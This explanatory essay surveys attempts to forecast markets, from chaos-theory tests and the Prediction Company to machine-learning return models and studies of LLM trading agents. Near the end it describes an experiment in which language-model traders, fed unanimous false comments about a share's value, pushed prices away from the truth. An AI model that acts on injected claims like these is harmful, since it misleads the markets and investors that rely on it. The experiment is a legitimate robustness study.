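A forecaster who can measure only x can predict its next value as well as one who also measures y, because y is always 0.3 times the previous x. The next x equals 1 − 1.4 × (current x)² + 0.3 × (previous x), so two successive values of x are enough.

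In 1981 the mathematician Floris Takens proved a general version of this. If a deterministic system has d dimensions, roughly the number of variables that matter, then under mild conditions 2d + 1 successive measurements of one variable are enough to determine the state of the whole system. A forecaster can then make a forecast without knowing the equations, by finding earlier sequences of measurements that closely resemble the latest one and seeing what followed them.

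The theorem assumes that nothing outside disturbs the system. Suppose outside events add a random amount to y at every step. The forecaster can work out each disturbance only after it has affected x, which is one step too late. In principle the forecaster can enlarge the system to include whatever causes the disturbances, but this increases d. Share prices respond to political, monetary, economic and psychological factors that are hard to measure in real time, as Giai Gianetto, Le Caillec and Marrec (2018) point out in *Estimating the predictability of economic and financial time series*. If a close match means agreement to within about a tenth of each variable's range, a system with three variables produces a close match roughly once in every thousand observations. With fifty variables, the rate falls to about one in 10⁵⁰. The practical hope was therefore for low-dimensional chaos, in which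 the rule has only a few variables.

### Counting the dimensions

The physicists Peter Grassberger and Itamar Procaccia devised a way to estimate the number of dimensions from the data alone. The researcher first cuts the series into n-histories, which are overlapping runs of n successive values. The researcher then chooses a small distance ε and finds the share of all pairs of n-histories that stay within ε of each other at every position. This share is the correlation integral, Cₙ(ε).

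Then the researcher shrinks ε and measures how fast the share falls. For points scattered along a line, halving ε halves the number of close neighbours. For points on a surface it leaves a quarter of them, and for points filling a volume, an eighth. If the share falls in proportion to ε to the power D, then D is the correlation dimension. In practice, the researcher estimates D as the slope of a graph of log Cₙ against log ε, then repeats the calculation with longer and longer histories.

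The table gives approximate shares for the tent map (the idealized rule for Lorenz's peaks) and for random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Length of history | Tent map, ε = 0.02 | Tent map, ε = 0.01 | Random, ε = 0.02 | Random, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| 2 | 2% | 1% | 0.16% | 0.04% |
| 3 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.0064% | 0.0008% |

The tent map and the random series look the same one value at a time, but they differ over longer histories. In the tent map, small gaps double at each step, so two histories must start closer together to stay close for longer. Halving ε still halves the share of pairs that stay within ε of each other, whatever the length of the history, so the dimension, which is the slope of log share against log ε, is 1. In the random series, each extra value has to match by chance. Halving ε leaves half of the close pairs for histories of one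 value, a quarter for two and an eighth for three, so the slope rises without limit as histories get longer. A slope that levels off is therefore a sign of a hidden rule, at least in clean and plentiful data.

### A dimension of six

In *Nonlinear Dynamics and Stock Returns* (1989), the economists José Scheinkman and Blake LeBaron applied these methods to weekly returns on a broad index of US shares. With histories of up to 25 weeks, the slope was only about 6. They also fitted a simple linear model to the returns and shuffled its errors into random order, which kept every value but destroyed any pattern in time. The shuffled series had a much higher dimension, so the order of the weeks mattered.

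In their review of this literature, *Martingales, Nonlinearity, and Chaos*, Barnett and Serletis (1998) count the result as strong evidence of nonlinearity and some evidence of chaos. The original paper's abstract is more cautious, with good reason, and reports only nonlinear dependence, meaning that returns are related over time in a way that a linear formula misses.

One problem is the amount of data. Series like this had about 2,000 observations at most, which make about 2 million pairs. In a six-dimensional system, shrinking ε tenfold cuts the number of close pairs by a factor of a million, so 2 million pairs become two. The physicist David Ruelle's rule is that an estimated dimension is meaningful only if it is well below 2 × log₁₀ of the number of observations. For 2,000 observations that limit is 6.6, and 6 is not well below it. Raising the limit to 12 would take a million weekly returns,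 or about 19,000 years of trading.

Small samples also bias the estimate downward. If weekly returns are independent, finding even 100 close pairs of 25-week histories among 2 million requires an ε so large that about two-thirds of all pairs of single weeks count as close. The graph is already flattening at that ε, because the share of single-week pairs that count as close cannot exceed 100%. Purely random bell-curve data would have a slope of about 18 there instead of 25.

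The shuffled returns suffered from the same bias and still had a much higher dimension, so bias alone can't explain the estimate of 6, but a random process can. In one such process, the market passes through long spells, each with its own volatility (the typical size of its moves), and returns within a spell are independent draws from a bell curve. The share of spells with a volatility below s is proportional to s³ when s is small. Two long histories will then stay within ε of each other almost only when both come from very calm spells. The chance of that is proportional to ε³ × ε³, or ε⁶, so the slope levels off at 6 however long the histories are. Shuffling the weeks makes it climb again. Yet nothing in this market is chaotic, and nobody could forecast whether it will rise or fall.

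### The BDS test and changing volatility

The correlation dimension also comes without a known margin of error. The BDS test, named after its original authors, Brock, Dechert and Scheinkman, has one. If returns are independent and all come from the same distribution, the chance that two n-histories stay close is the chance that two single returns are close, multiplied by itself n times. So Cₙ(ε) should equal C₁(ε)ⁿ, and the test measures the gap:

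W = √N × (Cₙ − C₁ⁿ) / s

N is the number of n-histories, and s estimates how much the gap would vary by chance. In large samples of independent data, W follows the standard bell curve, so it falls outside ±1.96 only 5% of the time. For the tent map with ε at 0.01, C₂ is 1%, but it would be 0.04% if the values were independent, so the test would easily reject independence.

The BDS test would also reject independence for many series that are not chaotic. "It is not a test for chaos," LeBaron (1994) warned in *Chaos and Nonlinear Forecastability in Economics and Finance*. For example, a market might have long calm spells and long turbulent ones, each making up half of all weeks, with a coin toss deciding the direction of every move. If two calm weeks have returns within ε of each other 30% of the time, two turbulent weeks 10%, and one of each 14%, then C₁ is 17% and independence predicts a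 C₂ of 2.9%. But the week after a calm week is usually calm too, so the actual C₂ is about 3.5%. With enough data, the test would detect the difference.

In 1991 the economist David Hsieh reported such tests on weekly US stock returns from 1963 to 1987, which firmly rejected independence. He concluded that the main cause was volatility that changes in a predictable way. Structural change could also produce this result, since a series that follows one rule in the 1960s and another in the 1980s does not come from a single distribution. However, Hsieh found dependence within shorter periods too. If low-dimensional chaos were the cause, forecasts based on similar past histories should have worked, but they did no better than a simple benchmark.

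Benoit Mandelbrot and Eugene Fama had noticed this pattern in the 1960s. Economists call it volatility clustering: large moves tend to follow large moves, in either direction, and quiet days follow quiet days. A standard model of it, known as GARCH, forecasts tomorrow's variance (the square of the standard deviation) from today's:

tomorrow's variance = a + 0.05 × (today's return)² + 0.9 × (today's variance)

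Giai Gianetto and colleagues use these two weights as typical of daily stock indices. If the market normally has a standard deviation of 1% a day, a equals 0.05. After a 5% fall on an otherwise normal day, the forecast variance is 0.05 + 1.25 + 0.9 = 2.2, a standard deviation of about 1.5%. The 95% prediction interval for the next day widens from about ±2 to ±2.9 percentage points. The excess variance then fades by 5% a day, so half of it remains after about 13 trading days. A 5% rise would have the same effect, and the model does not predict whether the next move is up or down.

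The search for chaos found that the size of market moves is predictable enough to help in setting forecast intervals, while their direction is hardly predictable at all. LeBaron found direction slightly easier to forecast in calm periods, especially in weekly exchange rates, but the gains on new data were small.

### Later claims, and the problem of noise

LeBaron concluded in 1994 that studies had found "little or no evidence for chaos" in any economic series. Some researchers claimed otherwise. The investment manager Edgar Peters reported a dimension below 3 in monthly financial data, but LeBaron doubted this result because no convincing simulations backed it up. Other researchers estimated a dimension between 6 and 7 for daily gold and silver prices, and a much higher one after shuffling the data, so the doubts about the weekly stock returns apply there too. Serletis and a colleague tested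 monthly black-market exchange rates for seven East European currencies and found signs of chaos in two, the Soviet rouble and the East German mark.

That study covered 35 years, and the process behind the data may well change over so long a period. Data recorded every few seconds or minutes avoid this problem because they provide thousands of observations within a few months. Abhyankar, Copeland and Wong used such data for the main British, American, German and Japanese stock indices in the autumn of 1991. They found nonlinear dependence in all four indices but no low-dimensional chaos.

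Many claims of chaos rest on a positive Lyapunov exponent, but random data can also produce one. A direct way to estimate the exponent is to find two past moments that were almost identical and measure how fast they drew apart. If weekly returns are independent with a standard deviation of 2%, two weeks whose returns differ by 0.01 percentage points will be followed by weeks whose returns differ by more than 2 points on average. This looks like a two-hundredfold growth of a tiny gap, but it is regression to the mean, because the researcher selected an unusually small gap and the next one was ordinary. Later methods reduce the problem by first fitting a smooth rule to the data and then calculating the exponent from the rule. *Transformers Beyond Order* (2025), which presents an AI forecasting framework for financial prices, still treats a positive exponent as a strong indicator of chaos, although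 a positive exponent alone does not justify that conclusion.

All of these methods face the same difficulty. Noise in a market blurs the measurements, but it also affects later prices, because each surprise changes the price and the next price starts from there. Barnett and Serletis accept that this kind of noise makes it hard, and perhaps impossible, to distinguish high-dimensional chaos from pure randomness. An extreme case is a computer's random-number generator, which is completely deterministic but has such a large internal state that none of these tests would find the rule in a few thousand outputs.

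Even if a test found chaos in prices, it would not show where the chaos came from. If chaotic weather affects harvests and harvests affect prices, the test might be detecting chaos in the weather. Barnett and Serletis, who had both published evidence for chaos in economic data, therefore argue that nobody knows whether the economy's own structure is chaotic, and that economists are no more justified in ruling it out than in asserting it.

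LeBaron had an economic reason for expecting the search to fail. To estimate a Lyapunov exponent, a researcher needs forecasts that start out good and then measures how quickly they get worse. He calculated what good forecasts would be worth, using the exchange rate between the pound and the dollar each Wednesday from 1974 to 1992. A trader who knew only whether the pound would rise or fall in the coming week would have earned about 1% a week, or 68% a year. Even after paying a high fee of 0.5% on every trade, the trader would have made about 30%. Reliable evidence of chaos would probably imply even better short-term forecasts, and competition between traders makes it unlikely that any market leaves such large profits unclaimed.

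AI has revived the idea in a different form. In *Scaling Law for Large-Scale Pre-Training Using Chaotic Time Series*, Takemoto (2025) trained neural networks entirely on artificial data, using 10 billion samples from Lorenz's three equations for each forecasting distance. The equations' variables stood for order flow (the balance of buying and selling), price changes and trading volume. Without retraining, the networks forecast Bitcoin prices from January and February 2025, at intervals of 5 to 60 seconds. A simple trading strategy based on the forecasts did better than one based on autocorrelation, the correlation of each price change with the one before.

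This result, from two months of one asset, is evidence that the networks learned something useful, but only weak evidence that Bitcoin is chaotic, which Takemoto assumes at the outset. A network trained on smooth swings and reversals may exploit similar swings in prices whatever causes them. Takemoto also found that, on the artificial data, forecasting further ahead with the same accuracy took exponentially more training samples. The useful range of a forecast therefore grew roughly with the logarithm of the amount of training data, much as it grows with the logarithm of measurement precision in any chaotic system.

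### The Prediction Company

Some of the people who developed chaos theory tested it in markets with real money. Doyne Farmer and Norman Packard, who had worked on the roulette project, founded the Prediction Company in Santa Fe, New Mexico, in 1991 with a third physicist, James McGill. In the 1980s Farmer and Packard had written algorithms that used chaos to improve short-term forecasts of turbulent fluids. Farmer said in Bloomberg's *Millennium Shuts Down Pioneering Quant Hedge Fund* (2018) that this success made them think they could predict markets too.

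They soon scaled back the idea. In an early magazine profile by Berreby, *Chaos Hits Wall Street*, Farmer conceded that the market is not low-dimensional and that a good understanding of its chaos was years away. The company looked instead for "pockets of predictability", moments when a few variables were enough to forecast the market. Farmer compared them to a lawn sprinkler running in a rainstorm, a simple system hidden by a complicated one. He thought forecasts could be wrong 45% of the time and still make the founders very rich.

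Economists told Berreby that such patterns might be flukes. Among hundreds of variables, some will fit the past by accident, and LeBaron said the real test was whether a pattern held out-of-sample, in data not used to find it. To guard against flukes, the company locked away part of its data, such as everything from 1982 on. Staff built a model on the earlier years and opened the rest only when they all agreed the model was ready.

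The methods the company eventually used had little to do with chaos. In his 2008 lecture, Farmer said that the important step was choosing the right features of the data and ignoring everything else. "Relatively simple regressions" then turned those features into forecasts. The founders did not understand where most of the patterns came from. At first human traders could overrule the models, but Farmer insisted on tracking the results, and the company stopped allowing the traders' changes once they had clearly lost money. According to Bloomberg, it later made occasional exceptions, such as after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

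Farmer also showed that, in data from 1975 to 1998, the correlation between one of the company's signals and a share's movement over the next two weeks fell from about 12% to between 3% and 5%. R² therefore fell from about 0.014 to 0.0025 or less. Such a forecast is almost useless for any single share, because even at its best it would narrow a prediction interval by less than 1%.

A fund can still profit by making many such bets. As a rule of thumb, its Sharpe ratio (the average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of returns) is the correlation times the square root of the number of independent bets in a year. A correlation of 0.05 on 3,600 bets gives a ratio of 0.05 × 60 = 3. Bloomberg reported the same ratio for the Prediction Company, though the firm combined several signals and bets on shares are never fully independent.

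The company made a small profit in futures, its first market. It had begun trading shares by 1996, with immediate success. The Swiss bank UBS bought it in stages from 1999, and the hedge fund firm Millennium took it over in 2013. It managed about $4 billion at its peak and had only one losing year, 2007. By then many firms were imitating it. Farmer guessed that about ten firms were trading this way in 1991 and about a thousand by 2008. Millennium closed the company in 2018, when it was still profitable but managed less than $350 million.

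This record is good evidence that share prices contained small, usable patterns for many years. It does not show that prices are chaotic, since regressions can exploit a pattern whatever its cause. Farmer now argues for chaos on other grounds. In a 2025 interview on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of EP 305*), he described work on abstract games in which players of limited intelligence keep adjusting their strategies. When a game is both competitive and complicated, the strategies usually change chaotically and never settle down. Farmer expects the same of stock markets. But with so many traders, such chaos would probably have many dimensions, and it would look like chance in price data.

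## Predicting stock returns with machine learning and AI

The signal that Farmer tracked grew weaker over two decades, as economic theory would predict. Unlike a weather forecast, a credible forecast of a share price changes what it predicts. Suppose a share costs £100 and traders learn that it will be worth £110 in a month. Nobody who knows this will sell for £100, so buyers quickly bid the price up until the remaining gain is only the normal return for holding a risky share that long. Anyone who acts on the forecast after that earns no more than the normal return, even though the forecast was correct.

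The efficient-market hypothesis generalizes this argument. In Eugene Fama's 1970 version, prices already reflect the available information, so they move only on news, which is by definition a surprise. The hypothesis still allows some forecasting. If investors demand a higher return for holding shares in a recession, when they can least afford losses, someone who recognizes a recession can predict higher average returns even if shares are priced correctly.

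### Why some gains remain

Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz showed in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) that a market cannot stay perfectly efficient. If prices reflected all information, research would earn nothing, so nobody would pay for it, and prices would stop reflecting new information. The market should settle where the gains from research just cover its cost. For example, a fund that manages £1 billion and spends £5 million a year on research has to beat the market by 0.5% a year to break even. If too many funds do the same research, the gain falls below 0.5% and some of them stop, which lets the gain rise again.

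Cheaper research should therefore mean smaller gains, and AI makes many kinds of research cheaper. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (2026) models a market in which a few investors switch to a stronger AI forecast. Their switch adds information to prices, but the investors who keep the weaker forecast then give less weight to their own evidence, which tends to make prices less informative.

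*Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), by R. David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff, examines 97 variables that academic studies had found to predict which shares would do better than others. For each variable, McLean and Pontiff followed a portfolio that bought the shares predicted to do best and sold short those predicted to do worst. (Selling short means selling borrowed shares, which makes money if the price falls.) Between the end of the original study's data and its publication, the average portfolio earned 26% less than in the study. After publication, it earned 58% less than in the study. At these rates, a portfolio that had earned 1% a month in the study would have earned 0.74% a month before publication and 0.42% a month afterward.

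Publication cannot explain the first drop. Researchers publish the patterns that did best in their data, and some of that success is luck, so regression to the mean would lower later returns even if no trader read the study. McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% drop as the most that luck can explain, and attribute the other 32 percentage points to traders who learned of the research. More of the return survived in shares that are risky and expensive to trade, as Grossman and Stiglitz's argument implies, because those gains cost more to collect.

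Meng and Chen (2026) model how mass adoption of AI would affect such gains. In their model, an excess return halves in ln 2 ÷ (θ + δ) years, where δ depends on how widely investors have adopted AI and θ does not. If an advantage would fade at 10% a year anyway, it would halve in about seven years. If AI-driven trading added another 25% a year to that rate, it would halve in about two years.

### What an R² of 1% is worth

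The best monthly forecasts of the whole US stock market have an out-of-sample R² of about 1% to 2%. An R² of 1% barely narrows a prediction interval, but it can still be worth money, as John Campbell and Samuel Thompson showed in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample* (2008). Their investor splits money between the market and a safe asset, and holds more of the market when its expected return is higher. On average, the investor earns this much above the safe return:

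without forecasts: S² / γ

with forecasts: (S² + R²) / (γ(1 − R²))

S is the market's monthly Sharpe ratio, and γ measures how much the investor dislikes risk. To judge whether an R² is large, the investor should compare it with S², not with 1.

Suppose the market beats the safe asset by an average of 0.5% a month, with a standard deviation of 4.5%. The monthly Sharpe ratio, S, is then 0.11 and S² is 0.012, so a forecast R² of 0.01 is nearly as large as S². If the investor's risk aversion, γ, is 3, the investor earns 4.9% a year above the safe return without forecasts and 9.0% with them.

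Much of that increase comes from taking more risk. Without forecasts, the investor always keeps 82% of the money in shares. With forecasts, the investor puts 8% in shares when the forecast is one standard deviation below its average, and 158%, using borrowed money, when it is one above. Someone who took the same overall risk without forecasts would earn about 6.8% a year, so the forecasts themselves add a little over 2 percentage points a year, before trading costs.

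Such a forecast is also hard to identify. An R² of 0.01 corresponds to a correlation of 0.1, which takes about 380 months, or 32 years, to distinguish from zero at the usual 95% level. Other traders may well have found the pattern by then.

### The dispute over model size

In *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (2024), Bryan Kelly, Semyon Malamud and Kangying Zhou argued that forecasters should use large models even when they have little data. Statisticians traditionally recommend small models in that situation, because a large one can fit the noise in past data. Kelly and his colleagues turned 15 standard predictors of the US market, such as dividend yields and interest rates, into as many as 12,000 random nonlinear combinations. They then fitted models to as little as 12 months of returns, with up to 1,000 adjustable weights for each observation.

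Countless settings of those weights fit twelve returns perfectly. The researchers used ridge regression, which penalizes large weights and so spreads small ones over many features. As they added features, a trading strategy based on the forecasts earned a higher out-of-sample Sharpe ratio. They argue this is because the true rule is too complicated for a small model to represent, while the penalty stops a large model from reacting too strongly to noise.

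Such a strategy can make money even when R² is negative. If a forecast has a correlation of ρ with returns and k times their standard deviation, its R² is 2ρk − k². When ρ is 0.1, R² is 1% for k = 0.1 and −15% for k = 0.5, although the direction of the forecast is equally informative in both cases.

Stefan Nagel offered a simpler explanation in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction* (2025). When a model has far more features than months of data, its forecast is a weighted average of the returns in those months, with the most weight on months when conditions were similar to today's. Conditions change slowly within a year, so the most similar months are nearly always the latest ones. Following the forecast then amounts to a momentum strategy, which bets that the market will keep moving in its recent direction and bets less when the predictors are volatile. That strategy happened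 to do well in the historical data.

To test this, Nagel ran the same method on artificial data in which returns tended to reverse. The model still followed a momentum strategy and did badly, whereas a model that learned from its data would have followed a reversal strategy. This is strong evidence that the 12-month models had not learned a complicated rule, but weaker evidence against large models trained on decades of data, where the latest months need not dominate.

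How a model uses its features may matter as much as how many it has. *The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity* (2026) compares a dense model, which gives some weight to every feature, with a sparse one, which selects a few. The dense model did better with fewer features, but its average return levelled off as more were added. The sparse model's average return kept improving, and it eventually had the higher Sharpe ratio.

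### A bound on what is predictable in principle

Chen, Kelly and Malamud (2025) argue in *Limits To (Machine) Learning* that even a model that fails out of sample can reveal that returns are predictable. Their argument covers linear methods, whose forecasts are weighted sums of past returns, and very wide neural networks, which behave in approximately the same way. Past returns contain noise, which the weights carry into each forecast. The amount of noise carried over is measured by L, the sum of the squared weights in each forecast, averaged over all forecasts.

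A forecast that averages 600 past months gives each a weight of 1/600, so L is 1/600 and the noise hardly matters. One that averages the ten most similar months has an L of 0.1. One that copies the single most similar month has an L of 1, so its squared error is at least twice the unavoidable minimum. In general, the squared error is at least 1 + L times that minimum. Rearranging this gives the bound:

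true R² ≥ (measured R² + L) / (1 + L)

The true R² is the R² that a forecaster who knew the exact rule would achieve. If returns were pure noise, the ten-month method should have a measured R² of −10%. If its measured R² is −2% instead, returns must be partly predictable, and the bound implies a true R² of at least 7%.

Chen and colleagues applied this to 14 monthly US financial series. They trained models with up to 20,000 random features on data from 1933–1989 and tested them on data from 1990–2024. For market returns, the models used to calculate the bound had a negative R², yet the bound implies that about 20% of the variation is predictable. For some of the series, the table compares the 95% lower limits with the best R² from a more flexible model. Only the first type of feature levels off at extreme values of the predictors.

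| Series | Lower limit, first type | Lower limit, second type | Best measured R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market return | 9% | 19% | 2% |
| Dividends relative to earnings | 67% | 41% | 42% |
| Gap between risky and safe corporate bond yields | 27% | 4% | 14% |
| Treasury bill rate | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Long-term bond yield | 27% | 15% | 1% |
| Inflation | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The bound seems to track real differences in predictability. Across the 14 series, the limits from the first type of feature had a correlation of 0.80 with the best measured R². A model reached the limit for Treasury bills, but the best model for market returns reached only 2%, and that figure is biased upward because the researchers picked the model after seeing the test results.

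The assumptions allow the true rule to take any form and to change over time, but they require the noise to be independent from month to month, unrelated to the predictors, and equally variable throughout. Real returns don't meet the last condition because their volatility comes in clusters. The researchers therefore rescaled each series by its average and standard deviation over the previous 36 months, capped extreme values and removed autocorrelation. The 20% refers to returns after this treatment, not to the returns an investor receives.

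A small failure of the last assumption could raise the bound substantially. Suppose returns are pure noise, with a variance 20% lower in the training years than in the test years. The measured R² is then −0.8L instead of −L, and the bound becomes 0.2L / (1 + L). That is 10% when L is 1 and approaches 20% as L grows, even though the returns are unpredictable. The researchers tested their method on artificial series with changing volatility, and the 95% limit never exceeded the true value in those tests. However, they report the highest of the 95% limits from many model sizes, which holds with less than 95% confidence.

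Kelly works at both Yale and the fund manager AQR Capital Management, and Malamud is a consultant to AQR. They state that their views are not necessarily the firm's. AQR invests with quantitative models and would benefit if more people believed such models can predict returns, so it would be valuable if researchers without that interest confirmed the findings.

One objection is that forecasters cannot use predictability that nobody can learn from the available data. The authors themselves call the true R² "infeasible". Irreducible error depends on the stated inputs, and no forecaster has an unlimited history of returns as an input. Each year adds only twelve months of data, and structural change makes the old data less relevant. The authors reply that the bound shows where searching for better models is worthwhile.

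The same objection removes one reason to doubt the result, which is the size of the gain it implies. A true R² of 20% would allow a Sharpe ratio of about 0.5 a month, or 1.7 a year, more than four times the market's in the example above. Competition should have eliminated such a large gain if anyone could collect it, but traders cannot compete away a pattern that they can't learn either.

### What a language model remembers

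Language models can read both news and prices, and many studies report that trading programs built on them beat the market. Most of these studies test the programs on past years, which can accidentally give the programs an unfair advantage in two ways. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe these in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*. In parametric leakage, the model's training data already contain the outcomes. In feature leakage, the test gives the model information that was not yet available on the simulated trading day.

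The first can be very large. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. The rank correlation between its guesses and the actual moves was 0.69, in a field where 0.1 is a good result. For periods after its training data ended, the correlation was 0.25, with a confidence interval that included zero. A backtest on 2022 would largely have measured the model's memory of that year.

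Wang also measured the second kind with a simple rule that needs no AI, which is to buy a share for a day after good earnings news and sell it short after bad news. Many backtests match news to prices by date, so a headline from 4.05 pm is paired with the 4 pm closing price. On 2026 data matched this way, the rule earned 0.32% per trade. When Wang used each headline's actual release time and traded at the next morning's opening price, the rule lost 0.07% per trade. The false profit came from 178 headlines published after the close, which seemed to earn 1.03% each, but the price had already moved by the next morning.

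In *From Knowing to Doing*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), mainly from Tsinghua University and the AI company StepFun, had ten leading models trade the 300 large Chinese shares of the CSI 300 index from January 2024 to April 2026. The models were given only prices and trading volumes, with company names and dates hidden to keep them from relying on memory. When the researchers asked ten models to identify the disguised shares, the best named the right company 3% of the time.

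When real company names were visible, one model bought shares in an oil company as a "defensive blue-chip", although nothing in its data showed what the company did. When the names were hidden, it made no trades in any of the 25 repeats of the test. But in the model that the researchers studied most closely, hiding names and dates changed the reasons for trades more than the results. Its median return was −2.1% with names and dates visible and −1.8% with them hidden.

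Five of the ten models beat the index, which rose 37%. But a portfolio can beat an index by holding more of whatever type of share is rising. Zhu and colleagues therefore split each return into three parts: the rise of the market, the model's preference for certain styles of share (such as recent winners or volatile ones), and selection, which is the remainder. The table shows this split for five models, in percentage points. The totals are sums of daily returns, averaged over several runs, so they differ from the compounded returns.

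| Model | Total | Selection | Style | Market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +70.3 | −0.7 | +29.2 | +41.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +51.8 | +0.2 | +16.6 | +35.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | +36.9 | −14.9 | +11.8 | +40.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +23.4 | −38.5 | +23.6 | +38.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | −23.7 | −77.8 | +22.0 | +32.1 |

All ten language models gained from the market and from style, but only Claude Opus 4.7 gained from stock selection, and only slightly. The four with the worst selection results also traded the most, replacing their whole portfolios 73 to 101 times a year, while the others replaced theirs at most 44 times. Conventional machine-learning models with no knowledge of language did at least as well. The best of the 18 that the researchers trained on earlier prices returned 87%, compared with 85% for the best language model, and had a much higher Sharpe ratio.

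Wang found similar results in the United States. Six models from four companies traded 56 large US shares in three periods: the crash and recovery of 2020, the falling market of 2022 and the rising market of 2026. None of the 91 runs showed a statistically significant gain from stock selection, and market and style factors accounted for 78% of the return in the median run. Runs of the same model that differed only in their random numbers ended 5.2 points apart on average. The best and worst models in 2026 were 8.7 points apart, so a ranking based on one run of each would depend heavily on luck. The models were small or mid-sized, and the strongest models might do better.

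The programs in Wang's test bought the shares with the most positive news. Yet the correlation between the news score and returns over the next five days was 0.004, and two models that Wang also ran without headlines earned just as much without them. The programs did follow instructions well. When Wang told one to keep 30% in cash in uncertain markets, it reduced its shareholdings by 30 percentage points.

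### Patterns in pure chance

*Do LLMs Understand Limit Order Book Dynamics?* (Chen and Glasserman, 2026) shows how a language model can act on a signal that predicts nothing, as people have long done. An order book is the list of offers to buy and sell a share that are waiting for a match. Chen and Glasserman simulated a small one with three price levels. Every order that the rules allowed was equally likely to come next, so knowing the book's history didn't help predict the next order once its current state was known.

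They trained a model of the same type as ChatGPT from scratch on 10 million sequences of these orders. It produced sequences that obeyed the rules more than 95% of the time, which suggests that it had learned how the market works, but its forecasts depended on the irrelevant history. In one example, two different series of orders led to the same order book. The model gave a 28% chance that the next order would be a certain offer to buy after the first series, but only a 0.2% chance after the second.

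Some of these false patterns resembled ones that traders look for. For instance, the more buy orders there had been, the fewer the model predicted next. A simple table counting which orders followed each state made almost perfect forecasts from the same data, so the training data did not cause the errors. A model with 1.5 billion adjustable weights instead of 86 million gave very similar results, and larger order books made the errors worse. The researchers did not test general-purpose chatbots or real markets, where some patterns may exist. But if a model finds patterns in pure chance, it is hard to tell a profitable pattern from a false one.

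### A live test in Spain

A live test avoids both kinds of leakage, because the outcomes have not happened when the models make their predictions. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk ran one at Spain's securities regulator, described in *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026). At the start of each month from April 2025 to January 2026, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity to score the 35 shares in the main Spanish index. They then tracked the returns from buying the five highest-scoring shares and selling short the five lowest-scoring ones.

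With a prompt that simply asked the models for scores, the portfolios beat the index by 0.35% a month, which is indistinguishable from zero. A prompt that specified twelve measures and the weight of each raised the margin to 2.24%. When people also checked the answers and had the models correct their mistakes, the margin rose to 3.04%. The mistakes were often basic. For the Spanish travel technology firm Amadeus IT, one model used the accounts of a different company, Amadeus Fire.

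This is the most favourable result for language models among these studies, but it is based on only ten months of data. For a typical chatbot with human checking, the 95% confidence interval for the monthly gain runs from about zero to about 6%. The reviewers sometimes continued checking after trading had begun, so they could have known how prices were moving, though they used only earlier information. The detailed prompt also told the models to favour cheap shares and took recent price gains into account. Some of the profit may therefore have come from investment style, as it did in the Chinese and American tests.

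The three methods earned very different profits but had almost the same accuracy. They correctly predicted whether a share would beat the index 55.4%, 57.9% and 57.1% of the time. All 35 shares counted equally towards accuracy, while the profit depended on ten.

### Good forecasts and good investments

The M6 competition measured forecasting and investing separately. For a year from early 2022, teams submitted forecasts and portfolios every four weeks for 100 assets, half of them US shares and half exchange-traded funds. A forecast gave the probability that each asset's return would rank in the top fifth, the second fifth and so on. Most teams' forecasts did worse than a rule that gave every asset a 20% chance of landing in each fifth. Spyros Makridakis and the other organizers also found little connection between the teams' forecasts and their investments. Xu and colleagues cite the competition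 as evidence that predictive skill is different from making profitable decisions.

An investor's return depends on the size of a price move as well as its direction. A share with a 60% chance of gaining 1% and a 40% chance of losing 2% will probably rise, but it loses 0.2% on average. An investor also has to consider how risky each asset is, whether several holdings will fall together, and how much to invest.

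*A Review of Large Language Models for Stock Price Forecasting* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes an experiment in which a wealth management firm showed people the next day's front page of the *Wall Street Journal* and let them bet on the US market. Participants guessed the market's direction correctly only 51.5% of the time. About 45% of them lost money, and 16% went bust. The same news can raise or lower prices depending on what investors already expected. For example, strong job figures may raise prices in a weak economy but lower them when people fear higher interest rates.

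The bankruptcies were avoidable. If each bet wins or loses the amount staked, someone who is right 51.5% of the time will increase their money fastest by staking 3% of it each time. Staking more than about 6% loses money in the long run, even though the forecasts are better than chance.

### When investors share one AI

The efficient-market argument assumes that traders who disagree will correct one another's mistakes. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, a group that includes the financial economist Andrew Lo, ask what happens if many of them rely on similar AI models. They separate each trader's orders into a part that pushes the price towards the share's true value and a remainder. If the remainders have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ with one another, the variance of their average over N traders is:

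(1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ²

Averaging across more traders reduces the variance that comes from their independent differences, but not the variance they share. One study tested seven language models on 64 trading scenarios and measured both parts. The variance for a single model was 0.021, and averaging any number of such models could not bring it below 0.010. Averaging a hundred independent traders would have cut it by 99%.

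The remainders of more capable models matched more closely. Across all 21 pairs of the seven models, scores on a general test of ability explained 58% of the variation in how closely the remainders matched, and having the same developer made no clear difference. This evidence is weaker than 21 independent comparisons would be, because each model appears in six of the pairs.

The group then simulated a market in which the true value of a share jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Some traders were copies of one language model, which could see the true value, and the rest traded at random. With more AI traders, the price followed the true value more closely. In a second experiment, every trader also received eight comments each round claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. This time, adding AI traders moved the price further from the true value. When all the traders were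 AI, the price's average error was five to seven times that in a market of random traders.

With neutral comments, every AI order pushed the price in the right direction. With false comments, the share of correct orders fell to 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The test was severe because the false comments were unanimous and told the traders to use the lower value, so it partly measured whether the models followed instructions. It also differed from real markets, where investors use different models and read different news.

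Shared forecasts can also change what they forecast. If many funds receive the same signal to buy, their purchases raise the price and make the signal look correct. Anyone who retrains a model on those prices may conclude that the model works, until the buying stops. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Meng and Chen, 2026) models this effect together with herding and investors' growing dependence on AI, and in its model each of the three makes the others worse.

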